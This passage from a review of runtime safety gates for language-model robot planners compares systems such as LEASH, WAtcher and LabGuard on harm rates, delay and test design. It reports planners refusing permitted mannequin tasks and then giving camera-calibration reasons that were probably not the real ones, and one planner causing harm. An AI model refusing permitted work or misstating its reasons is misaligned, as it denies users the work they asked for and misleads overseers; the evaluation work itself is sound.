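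WAtcher also tested a control that rejected as many chunks as its own check, but at random. The robot backs away after each rejection, so even random rejections can prevent some accidents if they are frequent enough. In 80 simulated runs per condition with randomised scenes, hazardous events occurred in 27.5% of runs without a check, 25.0% with random rejection and 10.0% with WAtcher's check. A perfect detector would have reduced this to 3.8%. WAtcher's benefit therefore came mainly from rejecting the right chunks. LEASH has no comparable result.

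### Delay and cost

A review takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds with Jev or the Decisions API, and about 12 seconds with GPT-6 Luna. LEASH lengthened simulated runs by only 1.66% on average across GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, from 245.21 to 249.28 seconds. The reviews cost an estimated $0.00522 per run, out of a total of $0.791.

The reviews add more delay than the increase in running time suggests. In early tests, a task needed ten or more reviews, which would take at least 15 seconds at Jev's speed. The average run grew by only about 4 seconds, so the rest of the average run must have become shorter, perhaps because refused tasks end early.

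The percentage is also small because these planners are slow. If a faster robot could finish a task in 40 seconds, ten reviews would add more than a third to that time. LEASH therefore suits robots that already pause to plan before each step, but a robot controlled by a VLA would have to use it much less often.

Choosing the faster reviewer, Jev, also means giving up some safe success. The slower reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, raised GPT-6 Astra's overall safe success from 80.80% to 88.41%. A designer could use Jev for most reviews and call a slower model when Jev rejects something, as long as the robot can safely wait. Zhu and colleagues did not test this combination.

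### Refusals near people

On the physical robot, four of the five planners each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely with LEASH, and all four failed the same two. One was to move a cleaver past a person's hand, and the other was to put a knife on the table close to the hand. A mannequin stood in for the person, and the blades were silicone.

In simulation, GPT-6 Astra safely completed 30 of 36 similar runs without LEASH. On the physical arm, it declined both tasks without moving the arm, as did GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. With LEASH, the planners lifted the arm in a few runs but never finished a task. Grok 4.7 attempted both tasks without LEASH and caused harm in both.

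When the researchers asked the models why they had declined, the answers cited camera accuracy and calibration errors. These were probably not the real reasons, because the same models started the task at once with the same cameras after the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overly cautious around people. That would fit the simulation results if the rules apply mainly when a person looks real. The researchers did not tell the models that the hand was fake to see if they would then start the task, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

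LEASH can't solve this problem, because a gate can only check what the planner proposes. The refusals also make the harm figures less informative, because if the robot never carries the knife past the hand, the test can't measure how well the reviews would protect the hand.

### What zero harm in 13 runs means

Four planners caused no harm in 13 physical runs with LEASH, but a fairly dangerous robot could also get through 13 runs by luck. If the true harm rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

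p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

Each planner's harm rate on such tasks is therefore below about 21% with 95% confidence, which is a weak guarantee for a robot that handles knives.

The same calculation shows which improvements could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 2 of 13 physical runs without LEASH. A robot with that harm rate would complete 13 runs without harm about 11% of the time, so Astra's improvement could be luck. GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 5 of 13 runs without LEASH. At that rate, 13 harmless runs would occur about 0.2% of the time, so Sol's improvement is almost certainly real.

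GPT-6 Astra's 276 harmless runs in simulation are much stronger evidence. If the runs were independent, they would put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the harm rate. But each of the 92 tasks ran three times, and many tasks differ only in the objects involved. If the three runs of a task always ended the same way, the bound would rise to 3.2%. If all the runs in each of the 19 task families ended the same way, it would be about 15%. The right bound is somewhere between 1.1% and 15%, and it applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark.

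### Tests with both a plan check and a command filter

No 2026 test seems to have combined a plan gate and a command filter on one physical robot and measured what each contributed. In April 2026, Li and colleagues listed unified runtime safety architectures and standardised evaluation among the field's open problems, and both are still unsolved.

The closest recent test took place in simulation. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) turned written laboratory rules, such as not mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, into checks that a program can run. Their system combines checks on planning and container contents with a filter that limits the arm's speed, joints and working area.

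They tested the parts in a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour from a weak controller. Without any safeguards, the robot succeeded in 10% of episodes and committed 2.8 violations per episode. The command filter alone raised success to 30% and cut violations to 0.9 per episode. The planning and semantic checks were less effective on their own, leaving between 1.5 and 2.1 violations. With all the safeguards on, success reached 40% and violations fell to 0.6. The software changed or blocked 3.2% of the actions, and the average episode took 27.4 seconds instead of 24.1.

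The result is weak evidence for using both kinds of check. It covers only one scenario, and every success rate is a multiple of 10%, so each condition may have had as few as ten episodes. With ten episodes, the difference between 30% and 40% is a single episode.

Another of their tests replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and showed how errors in translating the rules limit such a system. When people had translated the rules correctly, the checks caught 54 of the scenarios, and the software had no type of check for the hazards in the other 16. When a language model had translated the rules, the checks caught only 41.

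*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review the plan and generate limits for a barrier-function filter, such as keeping the arm away from users. In the hardware demonstration, two robots packed a spray can into a box, and one moved its arm back when a person approached.

That demonstration covered one task. On 40 planning tasks, the plan review cut safety violations by 47% with GPT-4o, but another language model counted the violations, and the robots did not carry out the plans. Khan and colleagues did not report repeating the hardware demonstration with the plan review or the filter switched off, so the demonstration can't show what each contributed.

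Other systems cover only the decision side or the action side. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes software with purely geometric safeguards, which plan routes around obstacles and keep the arm clear of them during contact. On SafeLIBERO, the safeguards raised collision avoidance by 57.5 percentage points and task success by 31.2 points over the same agent without them. SafeGate, by Obi and colleagues, checks both commands and plans and can halt the robot during execution, but it has no filter to correct a movement. Its results on a real robot are only qualitative.

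LEASH and a geometric filter would probably complement each other. In a separate comparison, Shan and colleagues found that a collision check with exact knowledge of the scene cut unwanted contacts from 52 to 11 in 400 simulated runs. But it reduced the number of runs in which an object fell only from 56 to 49, whereas WAtcher's learned check reduced it to 25.

### What a sound test should report

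A single harm rate can't show whether a gate works well. A test of a complete system should report at least these measures:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Harm | Count damage and near misses separately, and keep recording until the robot is at rest |
| Safe completion | Count finished tasks separately from correct refusals |
| Intervention rate | Record how often each gate rejects or changes something |
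| Wrong rejections | Replay rejected actions in a simulator, and run tasks without hazards on the real robot |
| Delay | Report the time per review, including the slowest ones, and the total time for finished tasks |
| Each gate's contribution | Repeat the test with each gate removed, and with the safety policy alone |

Recording until the robot is at rest avoids the flaw in the ReGuard test, where a simulated car appeared to stop safely because the run ended. The count of harm also has to be independent of the gate. In LabGuard's main simulation test, the safety software itself logged the violations, so the count would miss any hazard the software failed to recognise. Yang and colleagues used an independent check for the pouring task.

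Five conditions would separate the main effects in a robot with LEASH's reviews and a barrier-function filter: the planner alone, the planner with the policy, the policy with the reviews, the policy with the filter, and everything together. At 276 simulated runs per condition, the test would take 1,380 runs, well under half the number that Zhu and colleagues carried out.

Using the same scenes in every condition makes the comparison more sensitive. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the scenes where two conditions differ in outcome. Suppose a gate prevents harm in 12 scenes and causes harm in three where the robot was safe without it. If the gate had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the benefit is probably real.

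Obi and colleagues used this test to compare gates on the same commands. SafeGate approved slightly more of the safe commands than SELP, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Without pairing, researchers need many more runs, about 430 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 10% to 5%.

Shan and colleagues' physical test of WAtcher is a good model for the measurements, although WAtcher checks only short action chunks and has no plan gate. They staged three hazards with 20 layouts each and used the same layouts with and without the check. Two observers counted the hazards from video without knowing which condition they were watching. WAtcher left six hazardous runs out of 60, compared with 19 for a collision check based on depth images. In another 60 trials without obstacles, WAtcher raised three false alarms.

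A test should also give credit for useful questions. In RoboRisk, a planner that asked for clarification always received the same reply, which gave permission to proceed but added no facts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends monitors that ask the user when an instruction leaves out safety details. A test of such a monitor needs prepared facts for each scene that the user could supply, such as what is in a bottle, and it must count both useful and needless questions.
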